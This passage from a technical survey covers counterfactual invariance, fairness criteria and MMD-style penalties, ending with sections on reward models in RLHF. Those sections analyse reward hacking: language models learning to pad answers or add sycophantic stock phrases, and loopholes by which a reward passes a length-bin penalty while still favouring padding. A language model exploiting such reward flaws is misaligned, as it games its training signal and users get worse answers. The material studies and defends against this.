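Fawkes and Evans also show when an analyst can use data to determine whether the counterfactual distributions match within strata. If the strata form a valid adjustment set, this condition is equivalent to ordinary independence within them, which the analyst can test. But if the strata include a variable that Z affects and that directly affects the score, no further independence conditions imply that the counterfactual distributions match, or limit how far apart they are. The full input contains such a variable whenever the model uses something that Z changes. When only the name on a résumé changes, the analyst can define the strata by the rest of the text, but checking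 for matching within such a stratum means comparing a counterfactual pair.

### The dispute over demographic parity

Kusner and colleagues were the first to connect counterfactual fairness with demographic parity. By their Lemma 2, a predictor satisfies parity if the group and the features exactly determine every unmeasured variable it uses, and any observed variables it uses are independent of the group given those unmeasured variables. In the insurance example, U equals X − A exactly and is independent of race, so a premium based on U satisfies parity. If an insurer could only estimate U, the estimate might still carry information about race, and parity could fail. The lemma does not show that parity implies counterfactual fairness.

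Rosenblatt and Witter also argue that parity implies counterfactual fairness. Their proof treats the output of a predictor that satisfies parity as an unmeasured characteristic that stays fixed when the group changes. They acknowledge that parity does not imply counterfactual fairness when someone specifies the causal model beforehand, but in their setting the analyst is free to choose it. They therefore prove that some causal model makes the predictor fair, and this model need not describe how the data arose.

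They also tested their view on the law-school data, using two simple adjustments to an ordinary regression. One rescales each group's predictions to the mean and standard deviation of the whole population. The other takes each prediction's percentile within its group and substitutes the value at that percentile in the whole population. The table compares these adjustments with two of the methods from Kusner and colleagues. The p-value comes from a test for differences between groups defined by race and sex, so a small p-value is evidence against parity.

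| Method | Prediction error (RMSE) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on everything | 0.881 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁷⁹ |
| Kusner: estimated knowledge | 0.936 | 0.95 |
| Kusner: additive errors | 0.908 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Rescaling within groups | 0.919 | 0.98 |
| Matching percentiles | 0.921 | 0.998 |

The simple adjustments were more accurate than the knowledge method, with no detectable loss of parity. The additive-error method was more accurate still but clearly violated parity. None of these numbers measures whether an individual's prediction would change, because the data contain each student only once.

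Rosenblatt and Witter also propose that an adjustment should preserve the order of people within each group. If one Black man has a higher original prediction than another, his adjusted prediction should also be higher. Both simple adjustments preserve this order by design, while the methods from Kusner and colleagues considerably reordered a sample of 40 Black men.

Ricardo Silva, who also worked on the original counterfactual fairness paper, replied in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*. He finds the reordering unsurprising, since the methods use different information to predict grades that are hard to predict. When he applied the percentile adjustment to both the regression's predictions and the students' actual grades, the two orders agreed only weakly, so keeping the regression's order is not obviously desirable.

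His main counterexample, the standardized test result from the previous section, is the same as the rescaling adjustment except for its units. Suppose a school admits everyone whose adjusted score is above average. Half of each group gets in regardless of the correlation r between the scores a person would have in each group, but the share of people whose result would change with their group is arccos(r)/π. This share is zero at r = 1, about 14% at r = 0.9, a third at r = 0.5 and a half at r = 0. Rosenblatt and Witter hold the adjusted score fixed when the group changes, which amounts to setting r = 1. Silva treats r as a fact about the world, so an analyst can assume a value for it but cannot choose what it is.

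The two sides therefore disagree about rank preservation. If the original predictions preserve a student's percentile when the group changes, the percentile adjustment is invariant. A student at the 80th percentile of one group would also have been at the 80th percentile of the other, and would receive the population's 80th-percentile value in either case. The adjustment must also preserve order within each group. A predictor that gives a student at percentile p a score of p in one group and 100 − p in the other satisfies parity, but changing students' groups would change nearly every score even if every student kept the same percentile.

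Rosenblatt and Witter use a similar reversal to argue that counterfactual fairness can conflict with order within groups. In their example, everyone has a 50% chance of being charming, regardless of height, and a predictor forecasts success for short people with charm and tall people without it. They count it as counterfactually fair because a person's chance of a success forecast is the same at either height. But changing a person's height while keeping their charm fixed would reverse the forecast, so the predictor is not invariant. It also fails a stricter definition that Kusner and colleagues mention, which requires a person's actual and counterfactual predictions to be equal with probability one.

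### Ranks in many dimensions

Images, texts and the internal representations of neural networks consist of many numbers, so they have no natural ranking. One way to define an increasing map T without a ranking is to require (T(x) − T(y)) · (x − y) > 0 for any two different points x and y, but this condition is too weak for the earlier proof. It means only that T turns the arrow from one point to the other by less than 90 degrees. A 45-degree rotation satisfies it and leaves a two-dimensional standard normal distribution unchanged, yet moves every point by 77% of its distance from the centre.

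De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues require the map to be the gradient of a convex function, a stronger condition from optimal transport, the study of how to turn one distribution into another with the least movement. Yann Brenier proved that if the starting distribution has a density and both distributions have finite variance, exactly one map between them minimizes the average squared distance moved, and that map is the gradient of a convex function. In one dimension, such gradients are increasing functions. A 45-degree rotation is not the gradient of any function, so this condition excludes it.

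Their method assumes that X = f(Z, U), where U is a noise vector and f(z, ·) is the optimal transport map from the distribution of U to that of X under z. For an observed x, they invert the map for the actual z to recover u, then apply the map for z′ to u to get the counterfactual value. If X has the same distribution under z and z′, both are optimal maps from the distribution of U to the same distribution. The optimal map is unique, so the two maps are identical and the counterfactual value equals x. Under this assumption, matching the distributions of a representation across values of Z makes it counterfactually invariant.

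The proof requires X and U to have the same number of dimensions and to have well-behaved densities on bounded convex regions. It also requires U to be independent of the causes of X, which excludes hidden confounding, though the paper extends its results to some confounded cases. The resulting counterfactual is the true one only if the real mechanism is also an optimal transport map, and observational data cannot show that it is.

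The choice of noise distribution matters too. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues treat it as arbitrary, because an invertible map always connects one choice to another. This is harmless in one dimension, where every choice leads to the same percentiles. In several dimensions, a mechanism that is an optimal map from one noise distribution need not be an optimal map from another, so two analysts who start from different noise distributions can compute different counterfactuals from the same data.

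In one experiment with known correct answers, each case was a point on an ellipse, and the task was to work out where the point would have been at a different angle on the same ellipse. A neural network trained to approximate the optimal transport map had an average error of 0.76%, compared with 2.30% for a similar network trained without optimal transport.

They also generated counterfactual chest X-rays, changing the patient's recorded race, sex, age or disease. After they changed race, a classifier that infers race from X-rays performed almost as well on the new images as on real ones, with an AUC difference of 0.05 percentage points, compared with 8.64 for an earlier method. This shows that the images look right for the new race, but not that they match what the same patient's X-ray would have been. The researchers warn against reading such checks as evidence of causal validity. A diagnostic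 model that gave the original and generated images the same score would pass a test of invariance to the generator's edit, which may differ from the change that race would have caused.

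## Choosing which distributions to match

Without a second version of each input or an assumption about how scores would change, an analyst can still enforce a condition that every invariant model must meet. Veitch and colleagues choose between marginal and conditional matching based on whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text, and on what links the label Y to the nuisance attribute Z.

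### From causal structure to a matching condition

Readers vote a review helpful after reading it, so the text causes the label. With star ratings, the label causes the text, because the reviewer has an opinion first and writes the text to explain it. In both tasks a model predicts a label from text, so the format of the data doesn't show the causal direction.

Y and Z can be linked by a common cause or by selection. Product type is a common cause of sentiment and helpfulness if people who review books are more positive than people who review clothes, and book buyers also give more helpful votes. Selection arises from how the data were collected. If a data set includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and horror films attract that many only if they are excellent, genre and rating will be associated in the data even if they are unrelated among films in general.

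An invariant model can use only the part of the text that Z does not affect. The matching condition follows from how that part relates to Z.

- *The label causes the text.* Let Y be a film's rating and Z its genre, and suppose that fans of romantic comedies rate all films generously. Reviews of romantic comedies then contain more praise. A model that reads only the praise is invariant to genre, but it gives romantic comedies higher scores, which violates marginal matching. Among reviews with the same rating, praise is equally common in every genre, so the model satisfies conditional matching.
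- *The text causes the label, with a common cause.* Let Y be helpfulness and Z sentiment, and consider a model that reads only how clearly a review is written. If clarity is unrelated to sentiment, the model satisfies marginal matching. But among reviews with many votes, the unclear ones come disproportionately from generous, upbeat book buyers. Clarity and sentiment are therefore related within that label, and conditional matching fails.
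- *The text causes the label, with selection.* Suppose the data include only reviews that are popular or positive. Every negative review in the data is then popular, and so tends to be clear. Clarity is related to sentiment overall but not among equally popular reviews, so conditional matching is the right condition.

The selection case also requires the association to be "purely spurious": given Z and the part of the text that Z does not affect, the rest of the text provides no further information about Y. This assumption would fail if enthusiastic reviewers wrote longer reviews and the extra detail earned votes. The table gives the full result, Theorem 3.2.

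| Direction | Link between Y and Z | What an invariant model must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Label causes text | Common cause, selection or both | Conditional matching |
| Text causes label | Common cause only | Marginal matching |
| Text causes label | Selection only, purely spurious | Conditional matching |
| Text causes label | Anything else | The theorem gives no condition |

The last step is to add the corresponding MMD penalty, multiplied by a weight λ, to the training loss. Veitch and colleagues computed the penalty on batches of 1,024 examples and tried values of λ from 0 to 128. Other researchers have since applied independence penalties to reward models, as Demir and colleagues note.

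The procedure assumes that the part of the text that Z does not affect is related to Z only through the label or the selection. The book example fits this assumption poorly, because product type influences both the topic of a review and how positive it is. A model that used only the topic would be invariant to sentiment but would violate marginal matching, as the age-based model did with scanner brands. Veitch and colleagues concede that in such cases their penalty discards more information than necessary. If the data include product type, the adjustment sets of Fawkes and Evans suggest matching scores across sentiment within each type instead.

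### Why the two conditions conflict

When Y and Z are associated, a useful model cannot satisfy both conditions. In one experiment, Veitch and colleagues predicted whether a product review was about an item tagged as clothing (Y), with the review's sentiment as Z. They sampled the data so that 30% of the positive reviews and 70% of the negative ones were about clothing.

Suppose a classifier labels 90% of clothing reviews and 10% of other reviews as clothing, among both positive and negative reviews. It satisfies conditional matching, but it labels 34% of positive reviews (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) and 66% of negative reviews as clothing. With a hit rate t and a false-alarm rate u, the gap is 0.4(t − u), which is zero only if t = u. The classifier would then label clothing reviews and other reviews as clothing equally often, so its output would give no information about the product.

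Marginal matching also limits accuracy. If the classifier labels the same share r of each group as clothing, it must be wrong on at least |r − 0.3| of the positive reviews and |0.7 − r| of the negative ones. These error rates add up to at least 0.4, so if the groups are the same size, at least 20% of its answers are wrong. Conditional matching has no such limit, since a perfect classifier satisfies it.

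The wrong condition can also push a model away from invariance. Let a review's score, in log-odds, be g + cZ, where g comes from the words that Z does not affect, Z is 1 for positive reviews and 0 for negative ones, and c is the change in score when the sentiment changes. If the rest of the text is unrelated to sentiment among reviews with the same label, Bayes' rule gives the most accurate score this form, with

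c = ln(0.3/0.7) − ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ −1.7.

Within each label, g has the same distribution for both sentiments, so conditional matching requires c = 0, which is invariance. If g averages 2 for clothing and −2 for other products, it averages −0.8 among positive reviews and 0.8 among negative ones. Marginal matching then requires c = 1.6, because the two groups' mean scores must be equal. A strong marginal penalty would therefore replace one dependence on sentiment with another that is almost as large, in the opposite direction.

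Conditional matching is enough here because changing Z moves every score by the same amount, which preserves ranks.

### The 2021 experiments

Veitch and colleagues tested the procedure on BERT, a language model they fine-tuned as a classifier. They used pairs to check the result, but not to train the model.

The first test used Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery, cut to their first 20 tokens. The label, Y, indicated whether the reviewer gave four or five stars. The researchers drew Z at random and used it to choose which of two meaningless suffixes to attach to common words such as "the". They then resampled the reviews so that Y equalled Z in 30% of them, which left 13,315 for training and 3,699 for testing. Swapping the suffixes produced an exact counterfactual for each review.

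Since the rating causes the text, conditional matching is the appropriate choice under the theorem. Conditional matching reduced the share of flipped predictions to 1.4%, compared with 2.8% at best for marginal matching. A strong enough marginal penalty also made the predicted probabilities stable, but accuracy was then very low.

This test was favourable to matching because the suffixes have no meaning. A model can use them to improve its predictions only by shifting its scores up or down according to the base rates, much as in the g + cZ model, and conditional matching removes such a shift. When an attribute interacts with the rest of the text, as a name might with the type of job, a model has more ways to satisfy the matching condition while individual scores still change with the attribute.

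The second test used real sentiment, counting reviews with one or two stars as negative and those with four or five as positive. In one task the label was the clothing tag, which influences the text. The other task's label was whether a review had enough helpful votes, and the text influences those votes. The researchers created the association between sentiment and label in the helpfulness task by setting different vote thresholds for positive and negative reviews. To make pairs, they replaced listed positive adjectives in the reviews with random words from a negative list, and vice versa.

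In both tasks, the penalty that matched the causal structure reduced the average change in predicted probability. On the clothing task, the marginal penalty made the model more sensitive to the edits than it was with no penalty. The g + cZ model suggests this may be because a classifier that can identify clothing from other words gains little from using sentiment until a marginal penalty makes it offset the difference in base rates.

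The researchers also varied the association between sentiment and label in the test data. As it moved away from its training value, models trained without a penalty became sharply less accurate, eventually doing worse than chance on the helpfulness task. Models trained with the correct penalty were slightly less accurate on data like the training set, but their accuracy held up much better when the association differed.

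The third test used MNLI, a data set of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Annotators received a label and wrote a sentence to fit it, so the label causes the text. They often wrote contradictions using words such as "not", and a model can learn to rely on those words. The researchers let Z indicate whether such a word was present and measured accuracy in the worst of the groups defined by Y and Z. Marginal matching did not improve worst-group accuracy. Conditional matching improved it substantially and reduced overall accuracy only slightly. With too much weight on the conditional penalty, the model gave every input the same answer, so its worst-group accuracy was zero.

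The MNLI test involved no counterfactual pairs. Creating them by simply deleting "not" would usually have changed the correct answer, because the deletion changes whether one sentence contradicts the other. The result shows that the model relied less on negation as a shortcut, but it doesn't show whether individual predictions became invariant.

Besides the gap between distributions and individual inputs, Veitch and colleagues note that matching does not guarantee invariance because the condition can hold by accident even when Z affects the score. This can happen, for example, if some values of Z never occur in the training data or if the causal graph omits a common cause of Z and the text. They regard the lack of a guarantee as a basic limit of observational data and base their case for the method on experiments. In those experiments, matching reduced sensitivity to two particular edits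 in one family of models. The results do not give a flip rate for any other model or attribute.

### When an invariant model transfers to new data

The drop in accuracy on shifted data raises the question of when invariance protects a model from such shifts. Theorem 4.2 concerns new data that have the same causal graph and the same overall distribution of labels as the training data, but a different common cause or selection rule. Books might be rare in training and common in use, for instance. Under any of three conditions, the invariant model with the lowest expected loss on the training distribution also has the lowest loss of any invariant model on the new one:

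- The label causes the text.
- The text causes the label, the only link is selection, and the association is purely spurious.
- The text causes the label, the only link is a common cause, the association is purely spurious, and the effects of the text and the common cause on the label add up.

The theorem covers squared error and cross-entropy, two standard losses. The proof is short when the label causes the text. By Bayes' rule, the best prediction from the part of the text that Z does not affect depends only on how often each label occurs and how people write given each label, and neither changes. The requirement that effects add up rules out cases such as clear writing earning votes from book buyers but not from clothes buyers, because the value of clarity would then depend on the mix of products. The training data can come from a single source, whereas methods for finding invariance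 across environments need several.

The theorem compares invariant models only with one another. Theorem 4.4 addresses whether a model that uses Z might do better. Sometimes one does, because an invariant model can't use any feature that Z affects, even one that is informative everywhere. In the counterexample, Y and Z are binary and the input X is 1 exactly when both are 1. Y is therefore always 1 when X is 1, whatever the association between Y and Z. But changing Z can change X, so the only invariant predictors are constants. If Y and Z are independent fair coins, predicting Y = X is right 75% of the time, compared with 50% for a constant.

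If the association is purely spurious, requiring invariance discards nothing useful. If every value of Z also occurs with more than one label, the best invariant model has the lowest worst-case loss of any model over the new distributions that the theorem allows. In the helpfulness example, the association is purely spurious only if sentiment changes nothing in a review that readers find useful. If enthusiastic reviewers include more detail, a sentiment-invariant model must ignore that detail, even though it would help predict the votes in every data set.

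### A condition that implies a form of invariance

Veitch and colleagues enforce a consequence of invariance. In *Learning Counterfactually Invariant Predictors*, Quinzan, Casolo and colleagues (2022) looked instead for a condition on observed data that would imply invariance. They choose a set W of observed variables and call a predictor invariant if, among cases with the same values of W, its predictions would have the same distribution whatever value someone set Z to.

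The choice of W determines how strong this definition is. If W is empty, the definition reduces to interventional equality. If W includes everything the model reads, the definition is equivalent to counterfactual invariance, by the result of Fawkes and Evans described in the first section. For any W in between, individual predictions may still change, provided that the changes balance out among cases with the same W.

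The guarantee needs three assumptions:

1. The analyst knows the causal graph.
2. The data include a valid adjustment set S for the joint effect of Z and W on the label.
3. The observed values of Z and W determine the unmeasured noise behind W, so that each case has only one possible counterfactual version.

Under these assumptions, a predictor is invariant to W if its predictions are independent of Z and W together, given S. Quinzan and colleagues acknowledge that no data can test the assumption about noise, but argue that any method that guarantees invariance from observational data needs a similarly strong assumption.

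Their penalty is the Hilbert–Schmidt conditional independence criterion (HSCIC). For each value of S, it is the MMD between the joint distribution of the prediction, Z and W and the distribution they would have if the prediction were independent of Z and W. Unlike the penalties of Veitch and colleagues, it works for continuous attributes and for several attributes at once. To choose its weight γ, Quinzan and colleagues suggest training a model without the penalty, deciding how much accuracy to give up (5%, say), and finding the largest γ that stays within that limit.

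The condition is much stronger than independence from Z. In one experiment, the model predicted whether income exceeded a threshold, Z was gender and age, and S was race and nationality. The penalty made the prediction independent of gender, age, marital status, education and work, given race and nationality. A deterministic model that uses only these variables satisfies this exactly only if its prediction is constant for each combination of race and nationality. At full strength, the penalty would therefore produce a model that predicts income from race and nationality alone. This agrees with Fawkes and Evans's finding that in almost all discrete models, only functions of variables that Z does not affect are invariant.

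A developer would use a moderate γ and accept partial invariance. Quinzan and colleagues measured invariance in simulations by varying Z for each case and averaging the variance of the resulting predictions. In one simulated data set, raising γ from 0.001 to 1 cut this variance by about 97%, from 0.056 to 0.0014, while the squared prediction error rose from almost zero to 0.0028. A model that used only inputs unaffected by Z had zero variance and an error of 0.0046. In another data set, the same increase in γ cut the variance by only 11%.

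They also compared their penalty, HSCIC, with that of Veitch and colleagues on simulated data for both causal directions. Where the inputs cause the label, the two penalties gave equal variances (0.19 at γ = 0.5 and 0.18 at γ = 1). Where the label causes the inputs, doubling γ reduced the variance from 1.69 to 1.48 with HSCIC and changed it from 1.71 to 1.88 with the Veitch penalty, though the uncertainties were large. HSCIC also had the higher prediction error. Both data sets had a hidden common cause, which violates the assumptions behind HSCIC's guarantee.

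### Tests since 2025

Newer studies have tested both penalties on larger models. In *DISCO*, Kavak, Wolf and Wachinger (2025) compared them with their own penalty, sDISCO, which is based on distance correlation. This measure of dependence is zero only when the variables are independent. The label causes the input in all their tasks, so they used every penalty to enforce conditional matching. For HSCIC, this meant conditioning on the label instead of the adjustment set used by Quinzan and colleagues. The tasks included MNLI, predicting sex from photographs with skin tone as Z (FairFace), and telling water birds from land birds with the background as Z (Waterbirds). The table gives worst-group accuracy for MNLI and accuracy on balanced test data for the others.

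| Penalty | MNLI | FairFace | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 74.4% | 73.0% |
| Conditional MMD | 62.7% | 82.4% | 85.3% |
| HSCIC | 71.6% | 74.8% | 85.3% |
| sDISCO | 76.0% | 85.0% | 87.4% |

Conditional MMD gained only about one percentage point on MNLI, where Veitch and colleagues had found a large improvement. Kavak and colleagues used a much smaller language model, TinyBERT, which may account for some of the difference. HSCIC did well on MNLI but gave almost no improvement on FairFace. The penalty from *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning* (2022), which is related to HSCIC and takes less compute, had the best result on Waterbirds (89.4%) but reduced worst-group accuracy on MNLI to 51.6%. Penalties that are all zero under the same condition can therefore produce very different models, so the choice of penalty matters as well as the choice of condition.

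These scores measure accuracy rather than invariance. Kavak and colleagues also prove that conditional matching guarantees what they call causal stability if there are no hidden common causes. But causal stability constrains only the probabilities of predictions, so it also allows changes that cancel out.

The researchers did test sDISCO on true counterfactuals, using computer-generated images of simple shapes. The model had to tell large shapes from small ones, and the shape's horizontal and vertical positions were the nuisance attributes. Because the researchers controlled the generator, they could move a shape and leave everything else unchanged. Penalizing the model's dependence on both positions nearly eliminated its sensitivity to them, and penalizing only one reduced its sensitivity to both. They did not run this test on conditional MMD or HSCIC.

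## Matching reward scores across length bins and other groups

People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick one, and a reward model learns to give the chosen answer the higher score. Developers then train a language model to write answers that score well. If people tend to pick longer answers, perhaps because longer answers often say more, the reward model may learn to give higher scores for length itself, and the language model will learn to pad its answers. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, try to prevent this with the MMD penalty that Veitch and colleagues proposed for classifiers.

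Their goal is counterfactual invariance, but they consider it very hard to turn an answer of length 100 into a counterfactual one of length 50. Like Veitch and colleagues, they match distributions instead and acknowledge that this is only a necessary condition for counterfactual invariance.

### Adding bins to the preference loss

For one comparison, the usual loss is

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

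where r is the score and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) converts the gap between two scores into the probability that a person picks the first answer. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%.

The MMD compares two distributions, but length can take hundreds of values. Wang and colleagues therefore sort the answers into bins by length and compute the MMD between the scores in every pair of bins. The full loss is

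average preference loss + λ × (sum of the MMDs over all pairs of bins).

The experiments used 10, 20 or 30 length bins, and 30 bins make 435 pairs. The same penalty works for attributes with no natural order, such as whether an answer contains a certain phrase.

This is marginal matching, which they call unconditional. They also test a conditional version, which computes the penalty separately for chosen and rejected answers. Their causal argument supports only the unconditional version. That agrees with the theorem of Veitch and colleagues, because people read an answer before judging it, but only if a common cause is the only other link between length and preference. The conditional version also doesn't hold quality fixed, since a poor answer is chosen if the other answer was worse.

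### What the bins leave unpenalized

The penalty does not measure how scores vary with length inside a bin. Suppose each bin spans 100 tokens (words or parts of words), and the score rises by 0.01 per token within a bin, then drops by one point at the start of the next. If answer lengths are evenly spread, every bin has the same score distribution, but adding 50 tokens to an answer raises or lowers its score by half a point. A neural network is unlikely to learn exactly this pattern. Narrower bins would limit such patterns further, but each bin would hold fewer answers.

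Few answers per bin cause a problem of their own. In the length experiment, each GPU processed 16 comparisons at a time, or 32 answers. If each GPU computes its own penalty, 30 bins hold about one answer each. The simplest estimate of the squared MMD averages the similarity over all pairs in the sample, including each answer paired with itself. With a Gaussian kernel and n answers in each of two bins, its expected value when the two distributions are identical is

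(2/n)(1 − E[k(S, S′)]),

where S and S′ are independent draws from that common distribution. This is zero only if every answer gets the same score. With n = 1, the penalty therefore discourages any difference between a good answer in one bin and a bad answer in another. With the batches of 1,024 that Veitch and colleagues used for a two-valued attribute, this term is about 500 times smaller. A different estimate leaves out the self-pairs and removes the bias, but it needs at least two answers per bin and is very noisy with so few.

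Larger batches and narrower bins would reduce both problems, but this penalty, like any MMD penalty, would still not constrain how an answer's score relates to the score of its padded version.

### A reward that matches every bin and still favours padding

Suppose harder questions get longer and worse answers. An answer to a question of difficulty D has length L = D and quality Q = −0.5D + e, where e is how good the answer is for a question of that difficulty and is independent of D. Padding an answer makes it longer without changing its quality, so a reward equal to Q is invariant to length.

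If the reward is Q + 0.5L, substituting gives −0.5D + e + 0.5D = e. Since e is independent of D, it is also independent of L, so the scores have the same distribution in every bin, however narrow, and the penalty is zero. But padding an answer by one unit raises its score by 0.5, so a language model trained on this reward would learn to pad.

The invariant reward Q fails the same test. Its average falls by 0.5 for each extra unit of length, because the longer answers belong to harder questions. Both answers to a question have the same difficulty, and therefore the same length, so their scores differ by the difference in their values of e under either reward. The preference loss is therefore the same for both rewards, and the total loss is lower for the one that favours padding.

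Some invariant rewards do pass. One is Q + 0.5D, which gives a bonus for a hard question rather than a long answer:

| Reward | Effect of padding an answer by one unit | Change in average score per unit of length across bins |
|---|---|---|
| Q | 0 | −0.5 |
| Q + 0.5L | +0.5 | 0 |
| Q + 0.5D | 0 | 0 |

Because L = D for every answer in the data, Q + 0.5L and Q + 0.5D give identical scores throughout training. Only scoring a padded answer would reveal which one the model had learned.

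In real data, answers to the same question differ in length, which gives the preference loss some information about the effect of length. The bins can still fail. Let L = D + u, where u is the part of the length that varies between answers to one question, and let D, u and e be independent normal variables, with D and u having variance 1. Consider the reward Q + aL + bD. Here a is a bonus for length, which the model may have picked up from people's choices, and b adjusts for the difficulty of the question. The covariance between this reward and length is

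(−0.5 + a + b) + a = 2a + b − 0.5.

For any a, setting b = 0.5 − 2a makes the covariance zero, which for normal variables means independence. A model that can infer difficulty from the prompt could therefore keep its whole length bonus and satisfy the penalty by changing b. This doesn't change the preference loss, because both answers to a question receive the same adjustment. More generally, as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, adding any function of the prompt to a reward leaves the probabilities of people's choices unchanged. Training may not reach such a solution, but the loss doesn't penalize it.

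Comparing scores among questions of equal difficulty removes this loophole. With D fixed, the reward varies with length only through au, so matching requires a = 0. This is the adjustment-set approach of Fawkes and Evans, and it needs answers of different lengths at each difficulty. In the original example, L = D, so all answers at a given difficulty have the same length.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe the same obstacle for other features of text. Complete answers are rarely short, so preference data contain few answers that are both complete and concise, and separating the effects of completeness and concision takes a lot of data. The people who supply the data can also create misleading associations. Medical experts tend to ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon and prefer such answers, so a reward model could wrongly learn to favor jargon for all users. Kobalczyk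 and van der Schaar recommend collecting data with targeted changes to the answers, and some later reward models have been trained on edited pairs.

### What the experiments measured

Wang and colleagues built reward models from Llama-3 8B and used them to train language models by reinforcement learning. Most of their results describe what the trained language models wrote rather than how the reward models scored two versions of an answer.

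In each prompt of the sycophancy experiment, the user asks a question, suggests the correct answer and says they are unsure. The researchers put "Yes, you are right." at the start of the chosen answer in 80% of comparisons and at the start of the rejected answer in the rest. After training, they sampled 50 answers to each test prompt and measured the share of prompts for which all 50 contained the phrase. The share was 92.67% with the ordinary reward model, 62.64% with the unconditional penalty and 19.78% with the conditional penalty.

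These figures are hard to convert into how often the phrase appears. If every answer had the same independent chance of containing it, the figures would correspond to 99.8%, 99.1% and 96.8% of answers. The chance probably varies between prompts, so the real decline may be much larger. Since the user's suggestion is always correct, the experiment tests whether a language model learns to use a stock phrase, not whether it endorses users' mistakes. Wang and colleagues do not report a paired test, which would have been easy to do by scoring each answer with and without the phrase.

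For length, they trained 60 language models with different numbers of bins and penalty strengths, and compared them with 56 trained on the ordinary reward model, most of them with an explicit deduction for length. The bin penalties gave a better trade-off between answer length and win rate against the starting model. They also used reward models to rank 50 answers to the same prompt. Stronger penalties made the top-ranked answers shorter on average. This is better evidence than a comparison across bins, because an adjustment for the prompt cannot change the order of answers to that prompt. But the 50 answers differ in content as well as length, so the ranking doesn't show how padding any one of them would change its reward, or whether the reward had become neutral to length or started to favour shorter answers.

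The concept-bias experiment turned sentiment classification into a preference task, with the correct label as the chosen answer. In the training data, every positive review was linked to one concept, such as food in restaurant reviews, so a model could learn to treat the concept as a sign of approval. The bias score is positive if the model favours the label "positive" when a review mentions the concept, and negative if it favours "negative". The table shows average accuracy over three concepts, with and without the concept present, and the average absolute bias score.

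| Reviews | Ordinary reward model | Unconditional penalty | Conditional penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 69.6% accuracy, bias 13.9 | 97.4%, 3.8 | 98.4%, 0.6 |
| IMDB | 74.1% accuracy, bias 18.2 | 87.9%, 11.7 | 59.1%, 6.2 |
| Amazon shoes | 63.2% accuracy, bias 9.9 | 61.8%, 2.3 | 83.3%, 1.8 |

The conditional penalty gave the smallest average bias on all three data sets, but on IMDB it lowered accuracy by up to 21 percentage points, to not far above the 50% expected from random guessing. A model that guesses at random has no concept bias, so part of the reduction in bias on IMDB may come from the classifier getting worse. On the shoe reviews, the unconditional penalty was the one that did not improve accuracy. Wang and colleagues leave the reasons for this trade-off to later work. The bias score compares reviews that mention the concept with different reviews that don't, so it is not a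 paired measure.

Only the discrimination experiment used versions of the same text. For training, the researchers selected 35,567 examples containing demographic keywords and grouped the keywords into 60 bins, one per combination of four age groups, three gender groups and five racial groups. Some examples are probably in the wrong bin, because keywords such as "old", "white" and "black" do not always describe people. For testing, the researchers used 70 templates that ask for a yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether a patient should get priority for a kidney transplant. Filling a template with different ages, races and genders, or with names that suggest them, produces inputs that differ only in those details.

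They then fitted a statistical model to the decisions and reported a coefficient for each attribute, where lower values mean less discrimination. The average coefficient was 0.121 with the ordinary reward model, 0.084 with the conditional penalty and 0.058 with the unconditional one. But when names conveyed race and gender, the conditional penalty raised the gender coefficient from 0.181 to 0.264 while cutting the age coefficient from 0.261 to 0.060.

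The inputs are matched, but each coefficient averages over many templates, so opposite effects can cancel. The experiment therefore tests something close to interventional equality. The same model outputs could have given a flip rate for each template.

### A nearly flat length curve

The bin penalty requires someone to name the nuisance attribute in advance. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a reward model, CausalRM, that avoids this requirement. It compresses the network's internal representation of an answer into 128 numbers meant to determine the reward and 512 meant to hold everything else, and it computes the reward from the 128 alone. A small additional network learns to predict people's choices from the 512 numbers, while training adjusts the representation to make those predictions fail. Another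 component learns to rebuild the original representation from all 640 numbers, which helps keep information from being lost.

To test for length bias, Yang and colleagues sorted the chosen solutions to maths problems into buckets by length and averaged the reward in each bucket. The standard deviation of these averages was 0.03 for CausalRM, 0.09 for a reward model with the MMD penalty of Wang and colleagues, and 0.12 for ODIN, which trains separate outputs for length and quality. Without the additional network, CausalRM's standard deviation rose to 0.13.

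The test is more informative when it uses only chosen solutions, because these are the correct ones in these data, so differences in correctness cannot cause differences between the bucket averages. But comparing averages is a weaker test than comparing whole distributions. It would also give Q + 0.5L from the example above a standard deviation of exactly zero across buckets, even though that score includes L. Yang and colleagues define causal invariance as independence between the reward and the non-causal factors. This is marginal matching, which is a weaker condition than counterfactual invariance.

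They also measured robustness to a stock phrase. During training, they added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of chosen answers and 20% of rejected ones. In the test set, they added it to 30% of each, so it no longer indicated which answer people preferred. CausalRM picked the preferred answer 70.6% of the time, compared with 67.1% for the MMD penalty and 59.2% for an ordinary reward model. The phrase therefore misled CausalRM less often, but accuracy doesn't reflect changes in individual scores that are too small to reverse a comparison.

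Yang and colleagues ran one test on paired edits, which changed the correctness of the final answer, an attribute the reward *should* respond to. When they replaced the final answer in correct maths solutions with a wrong one and left the rest alone, CausalRM's score fell in 86.1% of cases, compared with 65.0% for the ordinary reward model. Changing a wrong answer to a correct one raised CausalRM's score in 86.6% of cases. These results rule out the possibility that CausalRM's length curve is flat simply because the model barely responds to anything. A corresponding test for length would pad each solution and measure the change in score.

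### When removing one bias strengthens another

A reward model that has become exactly invariant to length can still make a language model worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) study what happens when developers correct a reward for one unwanted feature and then train on it. The training may push harder on other unwanted features that remain in the reward. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution.

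The problem arises because developers usually test a reward model on a fixed set of prompts and answers, which Lamparth and colleagues call the audit distribution, while training moves the language model towards whatever scores well. In the standard setup, the training objective is the expected reward minus β times a measure of how far the language model has moved from its starting point, the reference model. The best solution gives an answer y a probability proportional to

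(its probability under the reference model) × exp(r(y)/β).

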